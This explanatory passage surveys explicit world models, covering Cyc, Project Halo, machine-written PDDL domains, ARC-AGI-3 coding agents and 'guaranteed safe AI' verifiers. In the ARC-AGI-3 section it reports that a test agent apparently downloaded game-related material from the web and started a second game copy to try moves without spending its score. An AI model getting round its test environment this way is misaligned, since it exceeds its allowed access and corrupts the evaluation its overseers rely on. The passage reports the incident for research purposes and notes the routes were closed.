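Winograd had argued against uniform provers on much less evidence. Experience with Cyc supports his view and also shows how much work the alternative takes. When Cyc is too slow at a new task, the team shows Cyc's reasoning to people who do the task quickly, asks them how they avoid such long chains of reasoning, and often writes another reasoner. Cyc's builders therefore had to supply methods as well as facts, as Winograd did when he wrote this kind of advice into his theorems.

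### Size, labor and cost

Cycorp published little after 1995, and most figures for Cyc come from Lenat or from people repeating him. After Lenat died in 2023, PlanetKR, a mailing list for knowledge representation researchers, reproduced an obituary in a notice titled *Douglas B. Lenat*. *Cyc*, Liu's long critical history from 2025, added an estimate of the money that went into the project.

| Date | Source | Hand-written statements | Labor so far | Cost so far |
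|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | Lenat | about 1 million | 100 person-years | not given |
| July 2023 | Lenat and Marcus | tens of millions | 2,000 person-years | not given |
| September 2023 | PlanetKR | over 25 million | over 2,000 person-years | not given |
| 2025 | Liu | 30 million | 2,000 person-years | $200 million |

These figures imply about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and an average of about 15,000 by 2025. Lenat had instead expected the program to take in knowledge faster and faster, with less help, after initial work that he compared to priming a pump.

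Lenat pointed out that the number of statements is also a poor measure of knowledge. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations and one rule that different occupations rarely overlap. Without the rule, it would have needed nearly a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A team that measured its progress by counting statements would have had a reason to write these out instead of using the rule.

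### What Cyc was for

In 1995 Lenat described prototypes that searched for captioned pictures and checked databases for absurdities, such as an employee apparently hired before he was born. He expected Cyc to improve word processors, speech recognition and computer games. In 2016 he considered Cyc essentially finished, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that it was ready for commercial use. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among Cyc's clients, for work on preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases.

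Lenat and Marcus describe a use of Cyc in medical research. Researchers had found statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, but many were accidental. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. In one case it connected a mutation to early osteoporosis through a protein and about ten further steps. The chain also predicted a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which the researchers could check in patients' records. Explicit statements suited this task because a doctor can examine each step.

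Stephen Wolfram, founder of the software company Wolfram Research, never managed to use Cyc himself. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) still called it "a magnificent experiment", but he thought it had shown that logic alone was not enough. Liu was harsher, concluding that Cyc had failed and showed no evidence of general intelligence. All its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that companies such as IBM and Oracle also sold, and Liu found no sign that common sense had given Cycorp an advantage.

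### Project Halo

Project Halo is a more direct measurement, because outsiders set the task and marked the results. Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's investment company, wanted to know whether a program could answer new questions about a science textbook. It hired three teams, led by the research institute SRI International, Cycorp and the German company Ontoprise. Each had four months to encode the same 70 pages of college-level chemistry, with 50 sample questions as a guide.

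Vulcan then moved the three systems to its own computers, where the teams could not change them, and gave the teams 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions from English into their systems' formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations gave the systems no extra help. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and explanations.

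| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | library of general concepts | nothing | part of Cyc |
| People who wrote the knowledge | knowledge engineers and four chemists | knowledge engineers | knowledge engineers |
| Multiple-choice answers correct | about 70% | about 70% | just over 50% |
| Running time | 5 hours | 2 hours | over 12 hours |
| Running time after later repairs | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | about 27 hours |

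Over the whole exam, most of the professors gave each system more than 40 percent for correct answers. That corresponds to about 3 on the exam's five-point scale, close to the human average of 2.82 and enough for credit at many universities. Vulcan had deliberately made the test hard and had not expected the systems to do so well. The explanations scored lower. Some of Cycorp's were more than 16 pages long, and their many trivial steps made the chemistry hard to find.

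Encoding the knowledge cost about $10,000 a page, which Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* also reported as one of the project's two big shortcomings. That is about $700,000 for each team, and at that rate a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. Ontoprise used 345 axioms to answer questions, so it spent roughly $2,000 per axiom, compared with an average of about $7 per statement in Cyc. Ontoprise's figure includes software, testing and explanations, but it is probably closer than Cyc's to the cost of knowledge that has to work in an exam. Ontoprise first encoded the text without looking at the sample questions, and its system could handle only about 30 percent of them. Revision raised this to about 70 percent.

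The domain was also favorable. Vulcan chose these chapters because they were fairly self-contained and required neither diagrams nor reasoning about uncertainty. The textbook also stated most of the facts in order, and nobody has written such a textbook of everyday life. All three systems failed badly on a few questions that a student would find easy, such as the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 in front of it. They contained the facts but had no method for comparing the two.

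*Project Halo Update* describes Vulcan's next step, AURA, a system that lets physicists, chemists and biologists write the knowledge themselves, without knowledge engineers.

### Was the effort too small or badly tested?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and Lenat's co-author in 2023, defended Cyc's aim more than Cyc itself. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, he granted that nobody would use Cyc as a replacement for language models, but held that getting machines to represent common sense and reason about it "still must be done". Some of the failures that he and Lenat found in chatbots that year, such as being unable to say whether Romeo dies during the play, no longer occur in current models. Their other argument has held up better, which is that Cyc can list every statement behind an answer and where each came from, while a language model's explanation of its own answer carries no such guarantee.

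Cyc's defenders can fairly object that Halo tested chemistry, not common sense, and that Cyc lost marks on multiple-choice questions for a reason that had little to do with its knowledge. When it could not find the right answer, it eliminated the wrong ones and sometimes returned more than one letter, which earned no credit. It did slightly better than the other systems on the longer calculation questions. But Vulcan also included 25 questions that went somewhat beyond the syllabus, some of which called for a little everyday knowledge. SRI's system did markedly better on these, although Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either rival's. Cycorp could have answered its critics by entering Cyc in public tests of common sense, but instead it withdrew most of its public material around 2015 and ended the free version, OpenCyc, in 2017.

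The claim that the effort was too small is harder to test, because the target size kept rising. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. Around 1990 he expected it to start learning mainly by reading at about 10 million facts, and in 2001 he put a typical person's knowledge at 100 million. Cyc has passed the first two figures without beginning to teach itself. It has not reached 100 million, so nobody can rule out that it would begin to at that size.

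By Liu's figures, the remaining 70 million statements would take about 4,700 person-years at Cyc's average rate and cost about $470 million. Money alone would not speed this up, because Lenat and Marcus reported that when Cycorp tried larger teams, the work lost coherence and total output usually fell. A team of 50, roughly the size of Cyc's, would need 94 years. At the much lower cost per statement that Liu calculated for the years after 2015, it would need about ten years, but those statements may have been mostly business rules that Cycorp's clients had already written down. Lenat and Marcus suggested instead that a language model could draft statements in CycL and Cyc could correct them.

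## Explicit world models written or learned by machines

Planning researchers have tried an arrangement much like the one Lenat and Marcus proposed for Cyc. A language model drafts a domain in PDDL, the standard planning notation, and other programs test the draft. The language model can rewrite the draft as often as necessary, so the labor that limited SHRDLU and Cyc matters much less. But the language model still has to choose suitable predicates, keep the actions consistent and list every effect, and something still has to detect its mistakes.

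### Learning rules from a simulated table

Machines learned explicit rules about blocks before language models could write them. *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2007) used a blocks world with simulated physics, in which tall piles fall over and the gripper often fumbles, two kinds of accident that Winograd had excluded from SHRDLU's world.

Their program started without any rules about what actions do. It learned them from examples, each consisting of the scene before an action, the action, and the scene afterwards. The scenes recorded which objects were blocks, how big they were and which object pressed down on which. One learned rule covers attempts to pick up a small block that sits on another block. It predicts that the gripper will lift both blocks 80 percent of the time, lift only the small one 10 percent of the time, and lift the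 small one but knock the other onto the table 10 percent of the time.

Many sets of rules fit the same examples, so the program gives each set a score:

score = Σ log₁₀ P(result of each example) − 0.5 × (number of conditions and effects in the rules)

The first part of the score rewards rules that make the observed results probable, and the second penalizes long rules. In a worked example, the gripper tries three times to put a block on B1. Without any rules, the program treats all three results as unexplained and gives each a probability of one in ten million, for a score of −21. It then adds and revises rules as long as the score rises, and ends with two. In the first rule, the block lands on B1 if B1 is clear. In the second, B1 has another block on top, and the block lands on that one half the time and on the table half the time. The rules' eight conditions and effects subtract 4 points,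 and the two uncertain results subtract another 0.6, for a score of −4.6.

Pasula and her colleagues tested the rules by using them to plan, awarding points for the average height of the blocks. Doing nothing earned 9.2 points, and a person directing the gripper earned 16.2. Planning with the program's full set of rules came close to the person's result. When the rules could use only the usual blocks-world predicates, such as "on" and "clear", they earned about as much as doing nothing. Rules need a concept of height to express that a tall stack is likely to topple, and a concept of the top of a stack to express that a gripper reaching for a buried block usually gets the top one instead.

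The program could invent these concepts itself. It defined "above" as a chain of "on" relations and then defined the top of a stack as the block that is above the others and clear. It found every concept the researchers had written by hand for comparison, and a few more. A designer therefore doesn't have to foresee the whole vocabulary, as Winograd had to.

The rules also earned about as much as doing nothing if they had to account for every result. In the successful version, a rule could assign some probability to unspecified events, such as a 22 percent chance that something else happens when the gripper puts a block on a small one. SHRDLU's theorems could not express that the model was incomplete. However, the simulator gave the learning program a complete and correct description of every scene, an assumption that Pasula and colleagues called "ultimately indefensible".

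### From an English description to PDDL

A language model has an advantage that the rule learner lacked, because its training text contains a great deal about blocks, kitchens and most other everyday things. Suppose a person gives it this description:

> A robot hand moves blocks on a table. It holds one block at a time and can pick up only a block with nothing on it. It can set a block down on the table or on another block that has nothing on it.

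The language model has to choose predicates and then write the conditions and effects of each action. A correct action for stacking block a on block b looks like this in PDDL:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?a ?b)
  :precondition (and (holding ?a) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (on ?a ?b) (clear ?a) (hand-empty)
               (not (clear ?b)) (not (holding ?a))))
```

These are the conditions and effects of stacking in the usual four-action blocks world. The entries with "not" list the facts that become false.

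*Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes a language model's version of this action with two mistakes. It omits that the hand becomes empty, and it makes b clear after the move, although the researchers wrote the opposite in their English description. The first mistake is easy to detect because the hand could never pick up another block after stacking one, so a planner would find no plan for most problems.

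Leaving b clear is harder to detect, because a planner still finds a plan for every problem. In Sussman's anomaly, which starts with C on A and should end with A on B and B on C, this plan works with the faulty action:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.
5. Pick up B.
6. Stack B on C.

In step 5 the hand takes B from underneath A, which the description allows because B is still "clear". One missing entry in the list of things an action makes false is enough to cause this error. The faulty plan is as long as the correct one, so even a planner that always finds a shortest plan might return it.

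### Finding and repairing mistakes

Yu and colleagues had a language model write eight drafts of a description, kept those to which the model assigned the highest probability, and had the model criticize and rewrite them for five rounds. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, this raised the share of 283 competition domains that passed a standard validator from 22 percent to 85 percent. Passing means little more than that the description is well formed, and the faulty stacking action is also well formed.

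They also planned with some of the descriptions. When they chose among 16 drafts without the rounds of criticism, they got plans for every problem in five domains and for none in the blocks world. Results tend to be all or nothing because every problem in a domain uses the same actions, so a mistake in describing one action can spoil every plan. When they added criticism, 81 percent of the blocks-world plans were correct.

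Other mistakes appear only when actions are combined. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that invents both "tile-clear" and "tile-free" for the same thing. If one action makes a tile "tile-free" and the next requires it to be "tile-clear", the second action can never happen, although each looks correct by itself. Winograd expected the same trouble when programmers extended a grammar of English, but here the machine makes the parts fit together.

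Their program repairs descriptions first one action at a time, then as a whole. It checks each action for errors such as undefined types, while a language model looks for duplicate predicates. The program then gives the whole description and one sample problem to two planners. If neither finds a plan, two language-model agents analyze the failure and debate what to change, and a third turns their conclusions into instructions for the next draft. The process runs for at most three rounds.

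On ten domains, the share of problems solved rose from 53 to 95 percent with the language model DeepSeek-v4-flash, and from 71 to 93 percent with GPT-5-mini. Nearly all the remaining failures were in Barman, a domain about mixing drinks, where the two models reached only 47 and 33 percent. Barman's actions have 109 conditions and effects, compared with 14 in the simplest domain. If a language model got each condition or effect right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 14 right 87 percent of the time and all 109 right only 33 percent of the time. Without feedback from the planners, GPT-5-mini's result in Barman fell to 7 percent. Larger world models still take more work to revise, as they did for Winograd, but a few million words of machine output now cover ten domains.

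### What counts as a correct description

Liu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a planner found a plan using the generated description. The faulty stacking action would pass this test on every blocks-world problem, because dropping a restriction never makes a problem harder to solve. Faulty descriptions also passed in their own results. In a domain called Movie, both language models left out 15 percent of the true effects but solved every problem. Across all ten domains, the descriptions contained 97 to 99 percent of the true conditions and effects, but Liu and colleagues did not count entries that should not have been there.

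Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *PDDLCoder*. They ran each plan in a simulation of the true domain, which the language model never saw, and counted it only if every action was possible and the last one reached the goal. Their program succeeded on 95 of 106 problems (90 percent). Language models that planned without writing a description solved at most 75 percent, so the explicit model helped.

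A language model chooses the program's next step, such as editing a file, checking its syntax, running a planner or asking a critic about the resulting plan. The critic is another language model that receives the English description and the plan but not the PDDL, so a mistake in the PDDL can't mislead it. In one of the test domains, a robot arm sorts colored rings on pegs. The English description doesn't mention that a ring can't move while another ring lies on top of it, and language models often produced plans that pulled out the bottom ring. The critic could reject such a plan because it had learned from its training text the kind of common knowledge that Lenat's team spent decades writing down.

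Plans that work are still weaker evidence than a correct model, since a description may allow other plans that fail. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, therefore compared plans in both directions:

score = ½ × (share of true plans that work in the generated description + share of generated plans that work in the true domain)

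If the description is too strict, some correct plans don't work under it and the first share falls. If it is too loose, some plans generated from it fail in the true domain and the second share falls. Every correct plan would still work with the faulty stacking action, so the first share would be 100 percent. If half of the generated plans failed in the true domain, the second share would be 50 percent, and the score, which is the average of the two, would be 75 percent.

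To help correct a description, their program can report either that a known correct plan fails, and at which step, or that a generated plan lacks an action that every correct plan must include in some form. GPT-5-mini wrote 20 descriptions for each of eight domains. Without feedback, 17 of the 160 got a perfect score, and with the most successful kind of feedback, 35 did. Even in the blocks world, which must be among the best-known domains in its training text, it never got more than 5 of 20 perfect.

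| Work | What counts as a success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | the description passes a validator | 85% of 283 domains, with Qwen2.5-Coder |
| Liu and colleagues | a planner finds a plan in the description | 95% of problems in ten domains |
| Laule and colleagues | the plan works in the true domain | 90% of 106 problems in four domains |
| Oswald and colleagues | sampled plans work in both directions | 22% of GPT-5-mini's 160 descriptions |

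The results differ partly because the four groups used different domains, language models and English descriptions, as well as different tests. But GPT-5-mini scored 93 percent on the second test and 22 percent on the last, which suggests that many usable descriptions contain errors.

Language models do much better when a person has already written the domain. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate video game testers' informally written goals into an existing vocabulary. All six got more than 92 percent right. A goal is shorter than a domain, and the predicates it needs already exist and mean the same thing in every action.

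### Programs written from observation

Sometimes a machine has no description of the world and has to find out the rules by acting. WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis presented in 2024, has a language model write a Python program that predicts what each action does. If a prediction doesn't match the recorded result, the language model revises the program, and WorldCoder then uses the program to plan. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) applies the same idea to a set of games with unstated rules.

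ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each with several levels. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many levels they complete and how many actions they need compared with people playing for the first time. Each game is a microworld whose designer has fixed all the pieces and rules. Winograd supplied SHRDLU with the rules of its table, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to work out the rules of each game.

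Rodionov used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gave it files with empty functions for predicting moves, drawing the screen and planning. The agent works roughly like this:

1. It makes some moves and writes down its current theory of the game as a Python program.
2. A checking program replays every recorded move through the Python program and compares the predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell.
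3. A fixed prompt asks the agent to simplify its program by replacing special cases with general rules.
4. The agent searches for moves that complete the level in the program, then plays them in the real game and stops at the first wrong prediction.

Step 3 is necessary because many programs fit a short record. If a red square has stopped at a wall in column 10, the agent could write that squares stop at column 10 or that they stop at walls. Both programs reproduce the record exactly, but only the one about walls is likely to work on the next level. The penalty on long rules in the simulated blocks world served the same purpose.

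With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58 percent, and with GPT-5.4 it completed 8 and scored 41 percent. In one game, the GPT-5.5 version made almost 1,600 moves without completing the first level. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong theory and keeps refining it instead of considering others. Replaying the record can't prevent this, because a wrong theory may fit everything that has happened so far.

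Early versions of the test had a different problem, because the games were closed domains but the computer that ran them was not. In one run, the agent appears to have found out which game it was playing and downloaded related material from the web. In another, it seems to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without using up its score. Rodionov closed these routes and discarded the results.

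### Whether the solvers need an explicit program

In a second study, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of the agent on the same 25 games. One had to keep only notes in English about how the game works. Another also had to keep a program, a third also had to simplify it, and the last also had to check it against the record. Their scores, in percent, were:

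| Language model and effort | Notes only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59 | 51 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73 | 70 | 73 | 75 |

The version that checked its program came first in every row, though sometimes by very little, and it used far more computation. An unchecked program was often no better than notes. A better language model or more effort usually helped more than any of the additions. Rodionov ran each combination only once per game, so small differences may be due to chance.

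In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the checked version completed every public level and scored about 99 percent. At the highest effort setting, the version with only notes also completed every level, using 41 percent fewer actions than people did. However, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the public games came out, and ARC-AGI-3's makers intended those games as an easier demonstration set.

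Even the agent with only notes wrote an explicit model, stating the rules in English. A person can read and correct these notes, but a planner can't run them. The agent could also write small Python programs as needed and discard them. The study therefore shows that a strong language model doesn't need a permanent, checked program for these games, but not that a solver could manage without stating any rules.

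The official scores rose just as quickly. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 percent, while people could complete all the games. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka". GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quoted these figures from ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". The 30-point gap shows how much can depend on the software around a language model. The scores count only levels and actions, so they don't show whether either model wrote down the rules.

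### Predicting a world without stating its rules

A machine can also learn to predict a world without writing any statements about it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play the part of an environment. Given the history of an episode and the latest action, such a model predicts the text that the environment would return. They tried this on five environments, with these results for Qwen2.5-7B:

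| Environment | Content | Predictions exactly right | Training examples after which improvement levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | household tasks | 99.9% | about 20,000 |
| SciWorld | simple science experiments | 98.6% | about 20,000 |
| TextWorld | text adventures | 70.6% | about 20,000 |
| WebShop | an online shop | 79.1% | about 70,000 |
| StableToolBench | requests to online software tools | 48.9% | more than 160,000 |

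The first three follow fixed rules, and the last two are open-ended. TextWorld's accuracy is low partly because the test counts a correct prediction as wrong if the wording differs.

Small errors could add up over a long episode, so Li and colleagues had other language models plan entire tasks inside the predicted world, then repeated the actions in the real environment. For the three worlds with fixed rules, the repeated actions succeeded 91 to 96 percent as often as plans made in the real environment. For WebShop the figure was 67 percent, mainly because the world model couldn't predict what a search of the shop would return. When the world model received real search results at the start, the figure for one of the planning models rose from 56 to nearly 100 percent. A machine can't learn what a shop has in stock from examples of other searches, and a person writing an explicit model of the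 shop would have to look it up too.

The predictions also became less reliable when the planner behaved differently from GPT-4o, which produced the training examples. In SciWorld, plans by the weaker GPT-4o-mini transferred only 49 percent as well as they should have. Adding training examples from several planners raised this to 81 percent. A model trained only on sensible actions has little basis for predicting the results of foolish ones, much as SHRDLU's theorems covered only what its hand would do.

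Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, contrast SHRDLU, whose rules have an explicit interpretation, with trained networks, whose workings are extremely hard for people to understand. When a hand-written rule makes a wrong prediction, such as one about stacking, a programmer who finds the fault can correct one line and know what the correction changes. Nobody can find the corresponding line in a network, so it has to be retrained on more examples, which may alter other predictions. However, nobody has to choose a vocabulary for a network, and the vocabulary was where the rules for the simulated blocks world first failed.

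These text models are already useful, even though they aren't readable. In WebShop, paying ends the episode and can't be undone. When GPT-4o could use the model to check up to ten times whether a purchase would be correct before paying, its success rate rose from 29 to 35 percent.

### Why mathematics is different

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line, yet they have trouble describing a bartender's work. Rodionov attributes the difference to how easily each can be checked. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can test every step against the definitions and the rules of logic, so a language model can try any number of proofs and lose only computing time on the wrong ones. In an unfamiliar environment, each test is an action that takes time and may be impossible to undo.

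One example is the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it on October 18, 2026, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day. OpenAI published both in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026).

Mathematics also avoids much of the interdependence that troubled Winograd, because a new theorem never makes an old one false. A mathematician who wants to study blocks with two supporters can define a new relation without changing the old one, and every theorem about the old one remains true. Winograd could not do this with "support", because people use the word both when one block holds up a pyramid and when two blocks hold up a bridge.

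The deeper difference is that in mathematics the definitions settle what is true. Someone could define the four blocks-world actions in Lean and prove that clearing the table and then building the towers always reaches the goal. The theorem would hold for everything that fits the definition, but no proof could establish that wooden blocks fit it. If the definition contained the faulty stacking action, Lean would also accept a proof that taking B from underneath A reaches the goal in Sussman's anomaly, even though the plan would fail on a real table.

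A planner with a validator can guarantee only that a plan works according to the description, just as Lean can guarantee only that a proof establishes its formal statement. Mathematicians checking a formal proof of a famous conjecture need to read only the statement and its definitions, most of which they have used for years. For the Barman domain, a person would have to check 109 conditions and effects against what happens when someone mixes a drink. A real bar would also involve things the description leaves out, such as wet glasses, impatient customers and an ice machine that breaks down.

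## Safety guarantees that depend on an explicit world model

Some AI researchers want to use proofs about explicit world models to keep powerful AI systems safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of proposals its name. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had each worked on a version of the idea. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

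- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues thought that testing alone could not justify enough confidence in an AI system's safety. ChatGPT went through months of testing before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A test also covers only the conditions in which it took place. A self-driving car may complete a million miles safely, but other drivers may later get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

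In the usual design, the AI system can act only after the verifier approves its proposed action, so nobody has to understand how the system chose it. People do have to understand the world model, but that may be easier, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. Planning programs already work somewhat like this, since a correct planner's plan is guaranteed to reach the goal in the model.

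The definition of a guaranteed safe system includes the demanding condition that the world model should cover every future effect of the AI system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. STRIPS needed a complete list of each action's effects for much the same reason.

### From no world model to a verified one

Dalrymple and colleagues ranked ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

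| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the program. |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings people can't inspect |
| 2 | A trained system that generates theories of cause and effect. People test it by checking that it takes theories from the scientific literature seriously enough. |
| 3 | Theories of cause and effect, possibly written by machines, that human experts have fully audited |
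| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a correct simplification of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world. |

The language models that Li and colleagues trained to predict how an online shop behaves belong at level 1. A machine-written planning domain could come close to level 3, but only after an expert had checked every condition and effect. Level 5 suits specifications that concern only a program's inputs and outputs, such as a requirement that a sorting program return its list in order. A specification about harm to people needs a model of what happens after the output leaves the computer. One system can combine several levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

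### Proving that a robot never drops a block

In SHRDLU's world, there is a short proof that no sequence of instructions can leave a block in midair. A block leaves the hand only when the hand lets go, and the theorem for letting go fails unless something supports the block.

A real gripper needs some physics. Suppose two fingers press on the sides of a block, each with force N. Friction on each side can hold up to μN, where μ depends on the two surfaces. If the block has mass m and the hand accelerates upward at a, the block stays in the hand as long as:

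2μN ≥ m(g + a)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. Suppose the block weighs 1 kilogram, the fingers press with 20 newtons, and the hand never accelerates by more than 2 meters per second squared. If the model gives μ as 0.5, friction can supply up to 20 newtons, and holding the block takes at most 11.8. This is true throughout every permitted movement, so the verifier can prove that the robot never drops a block.

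Then someone spills soapy water on the block, and μ falls to 0.2. Friction can now hold only 8 newtons, less than the block's weight of 9.8, so the block slips out even if the hand stays still. Every step of the proof is still valid, so rechecking it would not reveal the mistake, which is in the assumption about μ. Adding soapy water to the model is easy once somebody thinks of it, but the proof also depends on many other preconditions that nobody has listed.

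Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in the model itself. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, a robot proven safe for a thousand lifts, each counted as one step, has at least a 99.9 percent chance of staying safe. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound falls to about 37 percent. The value of ε can't be derived from the proof and has to be estimated from experience with real blocks, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

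### Weighing several theories

Bengio and colleagues proposed a system that would not rely on a single model of the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they called it Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. The theories would be explicit claims with probabilities attached. To find the chance that the robot drops a block, the system would average over the theories:

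P(drop | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(drop | theory)

Suppose one theory, with a probability of 98 percent, is that the block is dry and the robot drops it once in 100,000 lifts. The other, with a probability of 2 percent, is that the block is soapy and the robot drops it once in four lifts. The average probability of a drop is about 0.5 percent, so a safety rule that allowed one drop in a thousand lifts would forbid the lift. If the robot lifted the block anyway and dropped it, the probability of the soapy theory would rise from 2 to 99.8 percent.

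The system improves on a single model only if someone or something has proposed the soapy theory. With only the dry theory, it would put the risk at one in 100,000 and could not learn from the drop what had gone wrong. A machine trained on large amounts of text would probably propose the soapy theory, but it cannot consider every possible theory. Averaging exactly over all of them takes too much computation, so a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and its errors would affect the answers.

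Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. To keep it that way, Bengio and colleagues would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, or ask it only hypothetical questions. They proposed using it for scientific research, as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems, and as a tool for building more capable AI safely.

### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

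Critics reply that formal proofs have only applied to systems of symbols. NASA's engineers used formal methods to check part of the computer design that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, which also depended on the parachute, the wind and the physical condition of the electronics.

Critics think biology would be the hardest domain to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that screens DNA orders and rejects any sequence whose risk of harmful use is too high. Its world model would have to relate molecular structures to disease. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was an achievement, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the Anthropic researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such a model would take something like a thousand years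 of progress in microbiology. The amount of starting data would be another obstacle. Google's researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the whole.

Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, which helps a regulator who wants to challenge them. But a test on a real table depends less on what anyone anticipated, because the table may be wet whether or not the testers expected it. Neither proof nor testing can replace the other, because a proof covers every case within its assumptions and a test may reveal that an assumption is wrong.

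Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, its existence would show that accurate world models are possible. Language models weaken this argument, because a dangerous system might predict the world as well as a language model does without giving anyone a model at level 3 or 4.

A model can support a safety guarantee without being accurate if it is conservative, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. Instead of setting the friction coefficient μ at 0.5, the model could let it take any value between 0.15 and 0.6, and the verifier would have to prove that the robot is safe for all of them. The fingers would then have to press with about 40 newtons instead of 20. A model can treat people the same way, though they are much harder to predict than blocks. It might let a pedestrian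 move in any direction at up to running speed, without estimating how likely each movement is.

Modeling the world for a safety proof is easier than modeling it for planning. A planner needs a model that neither forbids actions that would work nor permits ones that would fail. For a safety proof, including an impossible outcome only makes the proof harder, but leaving out a possible one is dangerous. The faulty stacking action made this second mistake when it left B "clear" underneath A.

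However, allowing for worse conditions means gripping harder, which can cause damage. Forty newtons may crush a ripe tomato, and if the model also covered oil, with μ at 0.05, the fingers would need 118 newtons. If it covered every possible condition, no lift would count as safe. Someone has to decide where the range ends, which takes the same knowledge of kitchens that the critics say nobody can write down.

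SHRDLU supports the critics' point that a model can easily leave out something important. A proof that relied on Winograd's rule of one supporter per object would have failed as soon as someone built a bridge, in the same way as the proof about the dry block. But SHRDLU also shows that a model can be complete if its domain is closed.

Advocates can therefore start with domains that people keep nearly closed, as airport staff do with a runway. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesizer needs only a list of forbidden sequences, not a model of the human body. But it would still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list, so this guarantee is much weaker than one that it will make nothing harmful.

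Machines can now do much of the writing work that held back Cyc. Dalrymple and colleagues expected language models to write world models as programs and thought that accuracy would be one of the main challenges. The errors in machine-written planning domains support that concern. Checking also still takes labor, because human experts must audit all of a level 3 model.

Finally, the system can watch for signs that its model is wrong, which SHRDLU could not do. A robot with touch sensors could notice a block starting to slide and grip it harder. Monitoring works well when errors develop slowly, but a block that slips from 5 centimeters above the table lands a tenth of a second later. Switching off the main controller may also be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their design for a self-driving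 car, the backup has to meet a smaller set of safety rules under weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

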